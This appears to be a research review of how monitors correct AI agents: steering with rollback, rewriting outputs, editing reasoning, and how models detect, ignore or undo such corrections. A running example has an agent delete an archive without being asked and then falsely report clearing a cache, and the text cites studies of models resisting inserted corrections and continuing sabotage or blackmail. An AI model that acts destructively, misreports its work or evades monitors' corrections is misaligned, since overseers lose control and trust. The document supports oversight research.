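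The program then discards the latest token, adds a vector at layer 16 and generates a new one. The model always outputs its most likely token, so without the vector it would output the same token again. The vectors come from mathematics problems the model got wrong. Gupta and Kumar subtracted the activation at the first reversal from the activation at the same step of a correct solution, then grouped similar differences to obtain 142 vectors.

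They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and best-of-16 means taking a majority vote over 16 answers.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.8% | 79.8% |
| Steering without detection or rollback | 29.0% | 80.5% |
| Prompt to check each step | 19.8% | 76.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 36.2% | 88.1% |
| Rollback and steering | 44.0% | 81.6% |

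The gain on MATH-500 is large, and steering all the time achieved almost nothing. But Gupta and Kumar did not test steering after an alarm without deleting the token, so the comparison does not show how much the rollback contributed. Adding a vector before the next token might have worked just as well.

Part of the gain may have come from longer answers. Best-of-16 used 4,070 tokens per problem, or about 254 per answer, while rollback and steering used 752 for a single answer. The program averaged only 1.6 one-token rollbacks per problem, too few to explain the difference, so the steered model probably wrote much longer answers. Gupta and Kumar did not compare the methods at equal length.

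The detector's figures are also hard to reconcile. On 200 problems, 78% of its alarms came on problems the model got wrong, and it caught only 27% of the model's failures. At the model's usual failure rate, this would mean alarms on about a quarter of problems, but in the main test 62% of problems triggered at least one rollback. The method's way of picking a vector is also poorly justified. It picks the vector most similar to the current activation, which is the one it is trying to correct, and the mathematical argument for this assumes that the current and correct activations are already about the same.

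Gupta and Kumar found that activations at layer 14 predicted wrong answers better than those at layer 16, but moving both detection and steering to layer 14 cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.0% to 29.2%. They conclude that the best layer for detecting an error is not the best one for correcting it. They may be right, but they had built the steering vectors for layer 16, which put layer 14 at a disadvantage. A monitor could also read one layer and steer another, but they did not test this.

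## Rewriting the output after it is written

A monitor can pass the finished text to a second system, which edits it before anyone receives it. With steering, masks and rollbacks, the original model writes all of the text. Suppose the agent in the disk example has deleted the archive and reports, "I cleared the build cache and freed 40 GB." The monitor compares this with the record of commands, and the second system changes it to "I deleted the archive folder. The build cache is still there."

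*FactCorrector* (2026) describes the process as three functions:

y = M(x)

c = C(x, y)

y′ = R(x, y, c)

The model answers a request, a critic gives feedback on the answer, and a rewriter uses that feedback to revise it. The monitor is the critic and sometimes also the rewriter. The model takes no part in the rewriting, so it cannot block the edit. But the edit does not change the model's activations or what it was about to do next.

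Rewriting delivers a corrected version of the output, whereas blocking withholds it. Resampling and asking for a revision both rely on the same model, which may repeat its mistake. Rewriting avoids this but needs a rewriter that can supply the right text. *RISA* (2026), which corrects a model's mistakes about which requests to refuse, therefore handles the two kinds of mistake differently. If the model has answered a harmful request, RISA imposes a refusal. If the model has refused a harmless request, there is no answer to edit, so RISA has the original model write one.

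### Rewriting flagged answers instead of blocking them

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) compared blocking a model's flagged responses with rewriting them, using the same filter for both. Rewriting raised the share of useful responses from 85.7% to 95.0% and cut the share of blocked ones from 9.6% to 0.2%. Human reviewers judged all 117 rewritten responses safe and relevant.

However, just as many harmful responses got through, because the filter never flagged 30 of the 46 harmful responses and so the rewriter never received them. The percentages imply that the filter flagged 120 of 1,250 responses and that only 16 of those were harmful, so rewriting mostly saved harmless responses from false alarms. This makes rewriting attractive for a monitor that raises many false alarms, provided the rewriter does little damage to text that was already fine.

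### Whether the model sees the correction

After a rewrite, the application has to choose which version to send back to the model in the history. Suppose the agent writes "I'll delete the archive next", and the monitor changes it to "I'll leave the archive alone" only on the user's screen. The agent continues from its original sentence and may well delete the archive. If the edited sentence replaces the original in the context, the agent continues from the edited one, as it would from a prefill.

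Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, measured the effect of putting corrections in the context. Gemma-3-12B-IT wrote long factual answers while small classifiers read its activations and flagged claims that were probably false. The same model then reviewed each flagged claim in a separate context and chose to keep, retract or correct it. In one condition, a program added the correction to the answer just after the claim, and the model continued from there. In the other, the program stored the correction separately and kept it out of the model's context while the model wrote the answer.

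They also used reinforcement learning to train a version of the model to write better corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, judged which claims were false. The overall reduction in the table is the false claims that corrections resolved minus the correct claims that they wrongly changed.

| Model | Corrections | False claims written per answer | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 17.5 | |
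| Original | In the context | 13.0 | 31% |
| Trained | Kept out of the context | 15.8 | 31% |
| Trained | In the context | 9.7 | 57% |

These figures are for a single attempt at each correction. Choosing the best of 32 attempts raised the last reduction to 58%. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 points of this to the training, 13 to the corrections themselves, and 35 to the effect of the corrections on what the model wrote next. When the corrections were kept out of the context, the 35 points disappeared, but the corrections themselves contributed about 21 points instead of 13 because more false claims were left to resolve.

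Even corrections that usually failed reduced false claims in later text. The original model resolved only 21% of the false claims that the classifiers caught, yet it wrote 26% fewer false claims when its corrections were in the context. It made only about 4% fewer claims in total, so it was not simply saying less. The corrections seem to have made its later claims more accurate.

In this experiment, the false claim stayed in the text, followed by a visible correction such as "actually, let me check that". A silent rewrite would remove the mistake and leave the model no sign that it had made one. The model might be no more careful than before, so a silent rewrite may not produce the same 35-point gain.

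Putting corrections in the context also allowed a mistaken correction to disrupt the rest of the text, which happened in about 3% of answers. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly retracted its account and wrote that it did not know the case. It then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

False alarms did more widespread damage. About 85% of the alarms were right, but when the classifiers flagged a correct claim, the trained model almost always changed or retracted it. The original model left 29 to 44% of such claims unchanged. Training gave no reward for keeping a claim, which probably explains the difference. On average, the trained model resolved about three false claims per answer and spoiled one correct claim. Training had little effect on general ability. The model lost 2 points on MMLU, and its scores on nine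 other tests changed by at most 1 point.

### A correction system with separate parts for each harm

Earlier correction models such as Aligner (2024) ran separately from the model they corrected, so they had to process the whole conversation again. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a program can switch on partway through a text. One adapter, the router, assigns each response to one of six kinds of harm or to none. If it finds harm, the program switches on a second adapter trained to correct that kind of harm.

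The adapters reuse the original model's KV cache. Over a five-turn conversation, the wait for the first token of a correction stayed constant, while with ordinary adapters it grew as the conversation got longer. The application put each corrected response back into the context, but the test measured only speed, not whether the model behaved better afterwards.

Larger language models judged the quality of the corrections by comparing each one with the original response, using the definition of the relevant harm. The table shows how often a 70-billion-parameter Llama model preferred the correction on the SafeRLHF dataset. All three correctors use Granite 3.3 2B.

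| Harm | Prompted, with no extra training | One trained adapter | Full system with router |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Profanity | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Sexual content | 93% | 93% | 76% |
| Social bias | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Unethical behaviour | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| Violence | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The full system won most comparisons, but the same Granite model did at least as well with only a prompt. The individual adapters did too, so the router probably caused most of the loss by choosing the wrong adapter or none. Speed and flexibility are therefore better reasons to use this system than the quality of its corrections.

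Campbell and colleagues report an F1 score above 80% for the router. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases that the router finds, so it does not give a rate of false corrections. At an F1 of 80%, 10% or 30% of alarms could be wrong, depending on how many real cases the router misses.

The win rates do not measure how much the corrections reduce quality either. A flat refusal could beat a harmful response even if a better correction would have kept some useful information. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that corrections aimed at a single harm may be less relevant to the user's request. The system also corrects only one kind of harm per response, so a response that is both violent and biased may still be one or the other after the edit.

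### Finding the words to change

Changing a few words preserves more of a text than rewriting all of it, but the rewriter has to find the right words. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested this with LLaDA-Guard, a guard built on a masked diffusion model. This kind of model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. LLaDA-Guard compares how probable a text x is under two labels:

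s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

A positive score means that the "unsafe" label explains the text better than the "safe" label does. To find which tokens raise the score, LLaDA-Guard masks each one in turn and measures how far the score falls. It then masks the tokens that caused the largest falls and generates replacements conditioned on the "safe" label. Another guard, Qwen3Guard 8B, checks the new text. The process repeats until Qwen3Guard accepts the text or the number of changed tokens reaches the limit.

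Lek and colleagues compared this way of finding words with picking the tokens that receive the most attention when a guard model classifies the text. LLaDA-Guard filled the gaps in every case. The table shows the percentage of unsafe texts made safe under five increasing budgets.

| How the words were found | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, masking each token | 37.6 | 47.9 | 53.3 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
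| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3 | 38.0 | 46.4 | 50.7 | 53.0 |
| Twelve other guards, attention | 10.9–19.6 | 20.9–34.7 | 27.5–43.1 | 32.9–48.9 | 40.9–52.1 |

Finding the right words to change mattered most when the budget was small. With the smallest budget, masking each token made nearly twice as many texts safe as the next best method. A larger budget made up for some poor choices but changed more of the text.

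Success also varied widely by dataset. With the largest budget, the best method made 99% of unsafe texts safe on XSTest, 55% on ToxicChat and 17% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. These figures average 57%, but the table gives 60.7%, so the advantage at that budget may be smaller than it looks.

The experiment rewrote users' prompts rather than a model's output, and the only criterion for success was that Qwen3Guard classified the result as safe. In one example, LLaDA-Guard changed a request for the best ways to "cause the end of the world" into a safe but unrelated request for the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe".

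### Lost meaning and new errors

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) found that removing an offensive word can leave the harmful claim in place, while rewriting the whole text can change its stance or content. Small edits can also change the meaning. In one case, a substitution kept most of the words of a corrective remark but reversed its stance. A monitor therefore cannot judge a rewrite by how many of the original words it keeps.

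The rewriter can also be wrong about the facts. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), when a reviewing stage flagged an error on a nontrivial problem, its replacement was wrong more than half the time. The untrained Gemma model in Prasad and colleagues' experiment did worse: when it tried to correct a false claim, it succeeded 15% of the time, missed the actual error 73% of the time, and replaced the error with a new one 3% of the time.

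Whether such a rewriter is still worth using depends on the monitor. Let p be the share of alarms that are right, f the share of false passages that the rewriter fixes, and d the share of correct passages that it spoils. If both kinds of change matter equally, rewriting reduces errors only when

p · f > (1 − p) · d

For Prasad and colleagues' trained model, p is 0.85, f is 0.58 (counting successful retractions) and d is close to 1, so the gain of 0.49 easily exceeds the loss of 0.15. If the rewriter fixed only 15% of false passages and spoiled every correct one, more than 87% of alarms would have to be right for the gain to exceed the loss. False alarms matter less when the rewriter is only making a response safer, because rewording a harmless answer doesn't have to spoil it the way changing a correct date does.

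One remedy is to give the rewriter better evidence. Han, Avestimehr and He (2025), in *Bridging the Safety Gap*, trained a repair model with 1.6 billion parameters. It receives the question, a passage containing the relevant facts, the faulty answer and an explanation of the error. In a test on 100 records, it fixed about 81% of the false answers. A small rewriter can therefore correct a larger model when it is given a passage containing the answer, but this result is little evidence that it can fix errors without one.

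Without good evidence, withdrawing a claim is safer than replacing it, because the reader loses some information but doesn't get a new falsehood. When the untrained Gemma model retracted a false claim, it withdrew the right part 69% of the time, far more often than it managed to correct one.

### What the reader should know

A silent rewrite can mislead the user about how reliable the model is. If a monitor keeps fixing an agent's reports, the user may come to trust the agent with riskier tasks, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. The developer may also miss a recurring fault unless the application keeps the original text.

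Visible corrections reduce this problem. Prasad and colleagues' program put each correction next to the claim. Han and colleagues describe a simple program that searches a finished answer for links, checks whether they are safe, and puts a warning at the top if they are not. A language model cannot reliably write this warning itself, because it generates the top of the answer before the links. The program took about one second per answer, found every link, and classified their safety correctly 83% of the time. The five language models they tried took 9 to 35 seconds and were less accurate.

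A model may also notice that a silently edited turn in its context is not its own. An openly marked correction avoids this problem because it does not depend on the model mistaking the correction for its own words.

### A corrected report does not restore the archive

Some agents choose one item and tell the user about another. *Phantom Merge* (2026) studied this error and compared ways of correcting the final report. Each method received the same flagged claims, so differences in detection could not affect the result. On shopping tasks, revising the false claims and deleting them both left an error rate of 5.3%. On telecom tasks, deletion removed many more errors than revision. Revision can keep more of the report when there is evidence for a replacement, but deletion is still needed when there isn't.

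In the disk example, that evidence is the record of commands, which shows that the agent deleted the archive and left the cache alone. The monitor can therefore correct the report instead of just removing the false sentence. With the correction, the user can look for a backup before it expires. If the monitor only deleted the claim about the cache, the user might not discover the loss for months.

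The corrected report should also go into the agent's context. Otherwise, if the user later asks for more space, the agent may rely on its old report and assume the cache is already empty. Correcting the report does not restore the archive, though. To save it, the monitor would have had to block or repair the delete command.

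## How models notice, ignore or undo a correction

A correction can reach the model and still fail. Suppose the monitor in the disk example writes "the user never mentioned the archive" into the agent's reasoning. The agent might remark that it did not write that sentence, which would be detection, where a model reports interference. It might also say nothing, continue for a few lines and delete the archive anyway, which would be resistance, where a model returns to its earlier course. Resistance matters more for monitoring, because a correction that the model detects but follows has still worked.

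### Testing both on trivial preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured separately whether models detect inserted text and whether they resist it. To know what a model would have said without interference, they used trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They asked each model seven rewordings of each of 1,527 such questions and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Using harmless topics also avoided confusing resistance with the effects of safety training, since a model that abandons an inserted plan for world domination may be refusing to help with it.

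They inserted text into the model's turns in three ways. Altered reasoning was a few sentences that leaned towards one option and broke off mid-sentence. An altered answer was about the first 25 words of a reply. An altered earlier turn was a complete reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. To test detection, they asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else, and made it answer without reasoning first. To test resistance, they had GPT-5 judge whether the model's final position differed from the inserted one.

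When the inserted reasoning argued against Opus 4.5's preference, the model resisted 48.6% of the time and had a balanced detection accuracy of 67.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered cases the model reports and the share of unaltered cases it accepts, so chance is 50%. Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms, so a balanced accuracy of 67.6% means it reported about 35% of the alterations.

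The table combines the two measures for Opus 4.5. Wang and colleagues report the figures in the two middle rows, and the others are estimates based on the overall rates.

| Response to the inserted text | Altered reasoning | Altered earlier turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reported and resisted | 24% | 5% |
| Reported but followed | 11% | 4% |
| Resisted without reporting | 25% | 28% |
| Neither | 40% | 63% |

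Detection and resistance diverged in 36% of the trials with altered reasoning, 32% of those with an altered earlier turn and 40% of those with altered answers. In the altered-answer trials, Opus 4.5 most often reported the interference and went along with it anyway. With altered reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted about two thirds of the insertions it reported and about two fifths of those it did not, but across all eight models the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. Four of the models hardly ever reported an insertion but still resisted some of them.

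A model that resists a correction seldom complains about interference. In 63% of the cases where Opus 4.5 resisted, it used a mild phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection". In 40%, it wrote its usual answer without acknowledging the inserted position. It directly disowned or corrected the earlier text in only 27%. A monitor that looks for complaints would therefore miss most failed corrections, so it has to check what the model does next.

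### Why models resist text that opposes their preferences

Wang and colleagues also inserted text that argued for the option the model already preferred. The odds that a model departed from the inserted position were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text opposed its preference, and the ratio was highest for Opus 4.5. Whether the text opposed or supported the preference had a much smaller effect on whether the model detected the insertion.

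Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, since a model that prefers indie games is unlikely to abandon an argument for them. The rest probably arises because the inserted text favours one answer at each new token, while the question and the model's trained dispositions still favour its usual answer. The model can therefore drift back to that answer without recognising that it didn't write the inserted text.

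Style had the opposite pattern, affecting detection in some models but having no consistent effect on resistance. When other models reworded the insertions but kept the arguments, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Gemini 3 Flash. The lack of a consistent effect on resistance suggests that unfamiliar wording alone does not explain why handwritten sentences had less lasting influence than resampled ones in the earlier blackmail experiment. The handwritten sentences may have failed because of what they said, or because they did not fit the argument the model was making.

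The same correction from a monitor could therefore last in one agent and wear off in another. Suppose that in ten fresh runs of the disk task, the agent leaves the archive alone nine times. Deleting it is then a slip, and the correction returns the agent to its usual behaviour. If the agent instead deletes the archive in nine of the ten runs, the correction opposes a stable inclination and may not last. A developer can find out which case applies by repeating the task, much as Wang and colleagues repeated their questions. However, preferences about video games are very different from decisions about files, so the developer should also test how long the correction lasts.

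### Why four open models noticed so little

Napa, Singh and colleagues found much weaker detection in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (June 2026). They tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on science, general knowledge and mathematics problems, and altered half of the chains of thought, for example by adding an irrelevant step, deleting the second half or substituting another model's reasoning.

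The models did no better than chance at spotting changes to the reasoning when they weren't warned that it might have changed. When they were warned, they usually did only slightly better than chance, and the difference was often not statistically significant, even when half the reasoning was missing. They were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were recognising odd reasoning in general, not departures from their own style.

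The models located an irrelevant step in 42.5 to 89.5% of the general knowledge problems when told that someone had inserted one. They located a paraphrased or deleted step only a few per cent of the time. Detection fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but did not follow from the previous one. This is encouraging for a monitor, because its corrections should at least be relevant and so may be harder to notice.

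The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the open models also detected almost nothing, and the high scores came mainly from Claude models. Napa and colleagues expect closed frontier models to be better at detection, but could not test them because those models' APIs do not accept inserted reasoning.

The tasks also differed. An argument for blockbuster games contradicts a model's preference for indie games, and the model can detect this when it rereads the text. A paraphrased step in a mathematics problem leads to the same answer as the original, so there is no contradiction to detect.

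Wang and colleagues could not write into Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so they put the text in a visible block marked as thinking, which accidentally gave the model another clue. When the model explained why it suspected altered reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited an unusual structure, chiefly the thinking marker, which it rarely writes in reply to casual questions. These explanations may not give the real cause of its suspicion, but the 67.6% figure could overstate how well the model would detect text inserted into its actual reasoning.

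However, the figure understates Opus 4.5's ability to detect altered reasoning. When it was asked about interference and could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy reached 96%.

### Warning a model about insertions

Telling an agent that a monitor can write in its reasoning may make the agent more likely to resist what the monitor writes. When Wang and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Opus 4.5 about possible insertions, its resistance to them rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text was inserted. The warning also made Opus 4.5 depart from genuine earlier turns more often, 12% of the time instead of 1%.

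A similar warning could therefore make an agent resist its monitor's corrections. But Wang and colleagues described the insertions as an attack in their prompt and instructed the model not to let them steer it. Telling an agent that a trusted monitor sometimes adds corrections might not have this effect, or might even make the agent more cooperative.

A warning can also change a model's written reasoning without changing its actions. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes models given a false belief about the user's request. Without a warning, they reasoned from the false belief with no sign of conflict. When warned, they seemed to grapple with the discrepancy in their reasoning but still acted on the belief.

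The monitor does something similar in the disk example, because "the user never mentioned the archive" is also a claim about the request. The result suggests that an agent will often accept such a claim. It may accept a false one just as readily, so the monitor should check the user's message before it inserts anything. The monitor also should not treat visible hesitation as a sign that a correction has worked or failed.

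### How models react when nobody asks

Most of these tests ask the model whether someone has interfered, but agents are rarely asked that while doing a task. When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and asked 14 models just to continue it, the models almost never mentioned the change. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so unprompted.

Models are also bad at judging who wrote a long agent run. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all the coding runs it was asked about, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to say they had written a run if it had succeeded. Opus 4.5 based its judgments partly on hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by mistake. An application that edits an agent's history can leave similar traces even if the wording is perfect.

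Models do react to cruder interference. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), 19 open models of about 2 to 72 billion parameters answered simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from that word. Three language models judged the replies and could give each one more than one label.

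| Reaction | Range across the 19 models |
|---|---|
| Remarked that a word was out of place | 1–46% |
| Became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word | 62–97% |
| Still gave the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Stated that a word had been substituted | 0–1.3% |

Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted. Models that commented on the odd word usually attributed it to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. One began its answer about the capital of Australia with "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself to "Canberra".

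Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token it writes next. Average surprisal rose after the substitutions in all 19 models, but the size of the rise did not predict whether a model would comment. The largest rise was in gpt-oss-20B, which commented on the word in only 13% of its replies. Qwen2.5-14B commented most often, although its rise was only a third as large.

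The high rate of derailment is a reason to avoid forcing single words into a model's output. The risk from a single correction is probably lower than this rate suggests, because the program kept replacing "the" throughout the answer, even while the model was trying to repair it. A monitor would also choose a word that made sense.

### A reaction separate from the report

Models can react to text they did not write without showing it in their output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured models' uncertainty about the next token (entropy) as they read their own replies and other models' replies to the same questions. Each of five instruction-tuned models had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The difference was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size. It was absent in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which suggests that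 it comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Text that conflicts with a model's plans also raises the entropy of its output. When Asvin G. and Lindsey told an instruction-tuned model to think of a food, it usually settled on one before writing its first word. If they began its answer with "Haggis is", the rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the same words followed a question about haggis. In the base model, the rest of the answer had lower entropy than it did after the haggis question, perhaps because the model had no settled plan and the words narrowed its options.

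They then had Llama-3.1-70B answer a question and report whether someone else had started its answer (a prefill). After the model had written the answer, they replaced its stored computations for the question with those for a different question. In all eight topics they tried, this could make the model report a prefill when there was none. In the five topics where the model reliably detected prefills, it could also stop the model from reporting one.

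So the model seems to compare its answer with the question only when it has to report. Changing only the surprise-related part of the computation did not reverse the report, which suggests that the report and the rise in entropy have different causes. This may help explain why detection and resistance diverge, although higher entropy is not itself resistance.

If an inserted sentence raises the model's entropy, a monitor that intervenes when the model is uncertain could respond to its own correction and intervene again. It may need to ignore the first few tokens after an insertion, or use a different threshold for them.

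### Recovering from irrelevant steering

Steering inserts no text for the model to reject, but the model can still recover from its effects. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to organise a closet, and steered the models towards unrelated subjects such as cookery. They adjusted the steering strength so that the first attempt at an answer averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

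When steered, Llama-3.3-70B stopped and started again in 7.4% of about 4,900 trials, often with words like "wait, that's not right". The new attempt was better in about half of these cases, or 3.8% of all trials. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted and improved less than 1% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B never restarted without steering.

Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after drifting off topic raised its rate of successful restarts to 14.8%. Developers often give agents similar instructions. If a monitor adds a steering vector that pushes an agent visibly off course, such an instruction could make the agent undo the correction.

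McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model had to detect the steering in order to restart. They copied off-topic text from the steered runs into the model's turn and let it continue without steering. It tried to correct itself in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the matching steered runs. About 95% of these attempts succeeded without steering, and about 50% with it. Reading its own off-topic text was therefore enough for the model to restart, without detecting any change in its activations, and continued steering made recovery harder.

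It is less clear how the model stayed on topic after a restart while the steering continued. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered continuation. The average relevance score was 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of similar length, and 54.5 for the model's own text after a restart. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. But they took the model's own text from runs in which it had already recovered, which favours that condition. The unexplained part may therefore be smaller.

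The experiment also has limited relevance to useful corrections, because the steering had nothing to do with the task. An agent steered towards cookery while organising a closet soon writes something absurd, which prompts it to restart, but an agent steered towards caution might write "I should check with the user first" and have nothing to correct. McKenzie and colleagues list steering that matters for safety as an open question. Their 3.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would undo a monitor's steering. It is not an upper limit either, because they counted explicit restarts but not gradual returns to the topic.

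### Whether a model can tell that someone is steering it

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when someone had added a steering vector and to name the concept it represented. On concepts left out of training, Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and none of the trained models raised a false alarm on unaltered runs. A trained Gemma 2 9B detected vectors built by other methods when they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but almost none from methods that gave very different directions.

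Detection did not help the models resist steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the steering succeeded more often in all five after detection training. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This does not mean that detection itself makes a model easier to steer, because at high strengths the untrained models often wrote nonsense, which did not count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained ones remained fluent. The training also damaged the models more broadly. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1%.

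Other researchers dispute what such reports measure when a model has had no special training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes reported a concept that researchers had added to their activations. Every altered run in that experiment was also unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd, without tracking its activations in particular.

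Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect steering itself or only that something is unusual. They added runs in which they left the activations alone but used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell steered runs from normal ones fairly well, but they often labelled the prompted runs as steering too. Even when they could choose "a change to the prompt" as an answer, they couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

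*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) argues that the ability is more than an artifact of the prompt. Without training for the task, Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8% of the vectors added at one strength and never reported one when none was added. In another model, OLMo, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. The paper traces Gemma's reports to features in earlier layers that respond to the added vector and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also caused false alarms in 7.3% of unaltered runs. This suggests that ordinary training teaches models to deny noticing anything.

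These findings are compatible, because a real internal mechanism may produce the reports and still respond to many kinds of oddity. Normal runs are not odd, so the absence of false alarms on them does not show whether the mechanism detects changed activations specifically. Singh and colleagues' result counts against treating an ordinary model's report as evidence that someone has changed its activations. It does not refute the trained detectors, because the study left out models trained for the task. One of those, the trained Gemma 2 9B, correctly rejected random vectors 94% of the time.

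A developer can choose a channel before this dispute is settled. Models without special training rarely report being steered, and in the one direct comparison, learning to report steering did not help models resist it. A model that can detect steering could still be a problem if it behaved well only while steered, but these experiments did not test that.

### Results on newer models

Few results exist for models released since mid-2026, partly because providers have closed the channel needed for the tests. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, rejects prefills, so outside researchers cannot repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment on it.

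The nearest evidence comes from tests with harmful insertions, in which the UK AI Security Institute measured how often models continued sabotage already under way in their context. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, so newer models do not always resist them better.

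These models usually abandon a bad course of action even when their own earlier turns seem to have started it. This should help corrections that push a model back towards its trained behaviour, since the model already tends to behave that way. But a model that abandons sabotage may be refusing to do harm rather than rejecting text it didn't write, so the figures are weak evidence of how it would treat a harmless correction it disagreed with.

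### What this means for each channel

A correction sent as a message in the conversation openly comes from outside the model, so there is no disguise to detect. Models can still rank it below other instructions or gradually stop following it. Its openness may be less of a disadvantage than one might expect, because inserted text that imitates a model's style is harder to detect but does not seem harder to resist.

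In the reasoning channel, a monitor should therefore put more effort into the content of an inserted sentence than into disguising it. A relevant fact about the user's request is less conspicuous than a stock warning, and it gives the agent a reason to change course. If the agent returns to the archive anyway, inserting a reworded version of the sentence is unlikely to solve the problem.

Changing token probabilities is safest when the model already gives the permitted tokens a reasonable probability. Forcing an unlikely word may disrupt the text, as it did in the Sleight of Word tests. A mask that leaves the agent several natural alternatives should disrupt it less.

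Ordinary models have difficulty reporting that they are being steered, but a strong steering vector can produce text strange enough to make the model start over. This is another reason to keep the strength moderate and choose a direction that fits the task. The developer should test the vector with the agent's full system prompt, including any instruction to stay on topic.

A model should be least likely to notice a correction made by resampling, because it wrote the replacement text itself. But resampling doesn't protect against an action the model is consistently inclined to take. If an agent would delete an archive in most reruns, it may try again a few steps after the monitor accepts a resampled sentence.

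A model may undo a silent rewrite of an earlier turn without reporting the change. When such rewrites opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 reported only about 9% of them but went back to its own position in about a third of cases. If a monitor silently changes an agent's plan to "leave the archive alone", the agent could still return to deleting it. The monitor should therefore keep checking the agent's actions after the edit and be ready to block the delete command.

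## Experiments that change the channel and keep the monitor

How often a correction works depends on the monitor, the model and the task, as well as the channel. Suppose a reminder corrects 30% of the runs that one monitor flags, and a steering vector corrects 50% of the runs that another monitor flags. The difference may arise because the second monitor flags runs earlier, or flags only runs that are easy to correct. To compare channels, an experiment has to keep the monitor, the model and the tasks the same and change only what happens after a run is flagged.

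Few studies change the channel while keeping the monitor fixed. Researchers usually propose a complete system and compare it with other complete systems, each with its own detector. Comparing all six channels also requires a model with public weights. Even with a fixed monitor, runs are sure to be treated alike only until the first alarm, because the corrected runs then diverge and trigger different alarms. The cleanest design copies a run at the alarm and continues each copy with a different correction. ToolSafe came close to changing only the channel by putting one guard into two systems. The blackmail experiments in *Thought Branches* compared resampled and handwritten sentences, but without a monitor.

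### Three corrections after the same rollback

Hu and colleagues made this kind of comparison with CARE, their hidden-buffer rollback method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and the same guard read the replies in every condition. After an alarm, the program had up to five attempts to refill the 40-token buffer, and only the way of refilling it differed between conditions.

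The first method subtracts the logits of an unsafe model, which is an uncensored version of the same Qwen model with a system prompt that tells it to obey every command:

z′ = z − a · z_unsafe

The second, reward-guided decoding, takes the ten most likely tokens and raises each one's logit according to how safe the guard rates the text with that token added. The third prompts the model to criticise its own reply, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism goes into the buffer, and the model continues from there.

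The table gives the results at the strongest setting of the two logit methods. Quality is how often GPT-4o preferred the reply to one it had written. The last column is the average number of tokens a user waited for, including the first 40.

| How the buffer was refilled | Harmful replies | Quality | Tokens waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66.2 |
| Unsafe-model subtraction | 4.57% | 49.6 | 57.7 |
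| Reward-guided decoding | 6.59% | 56.2 | 61.1 |
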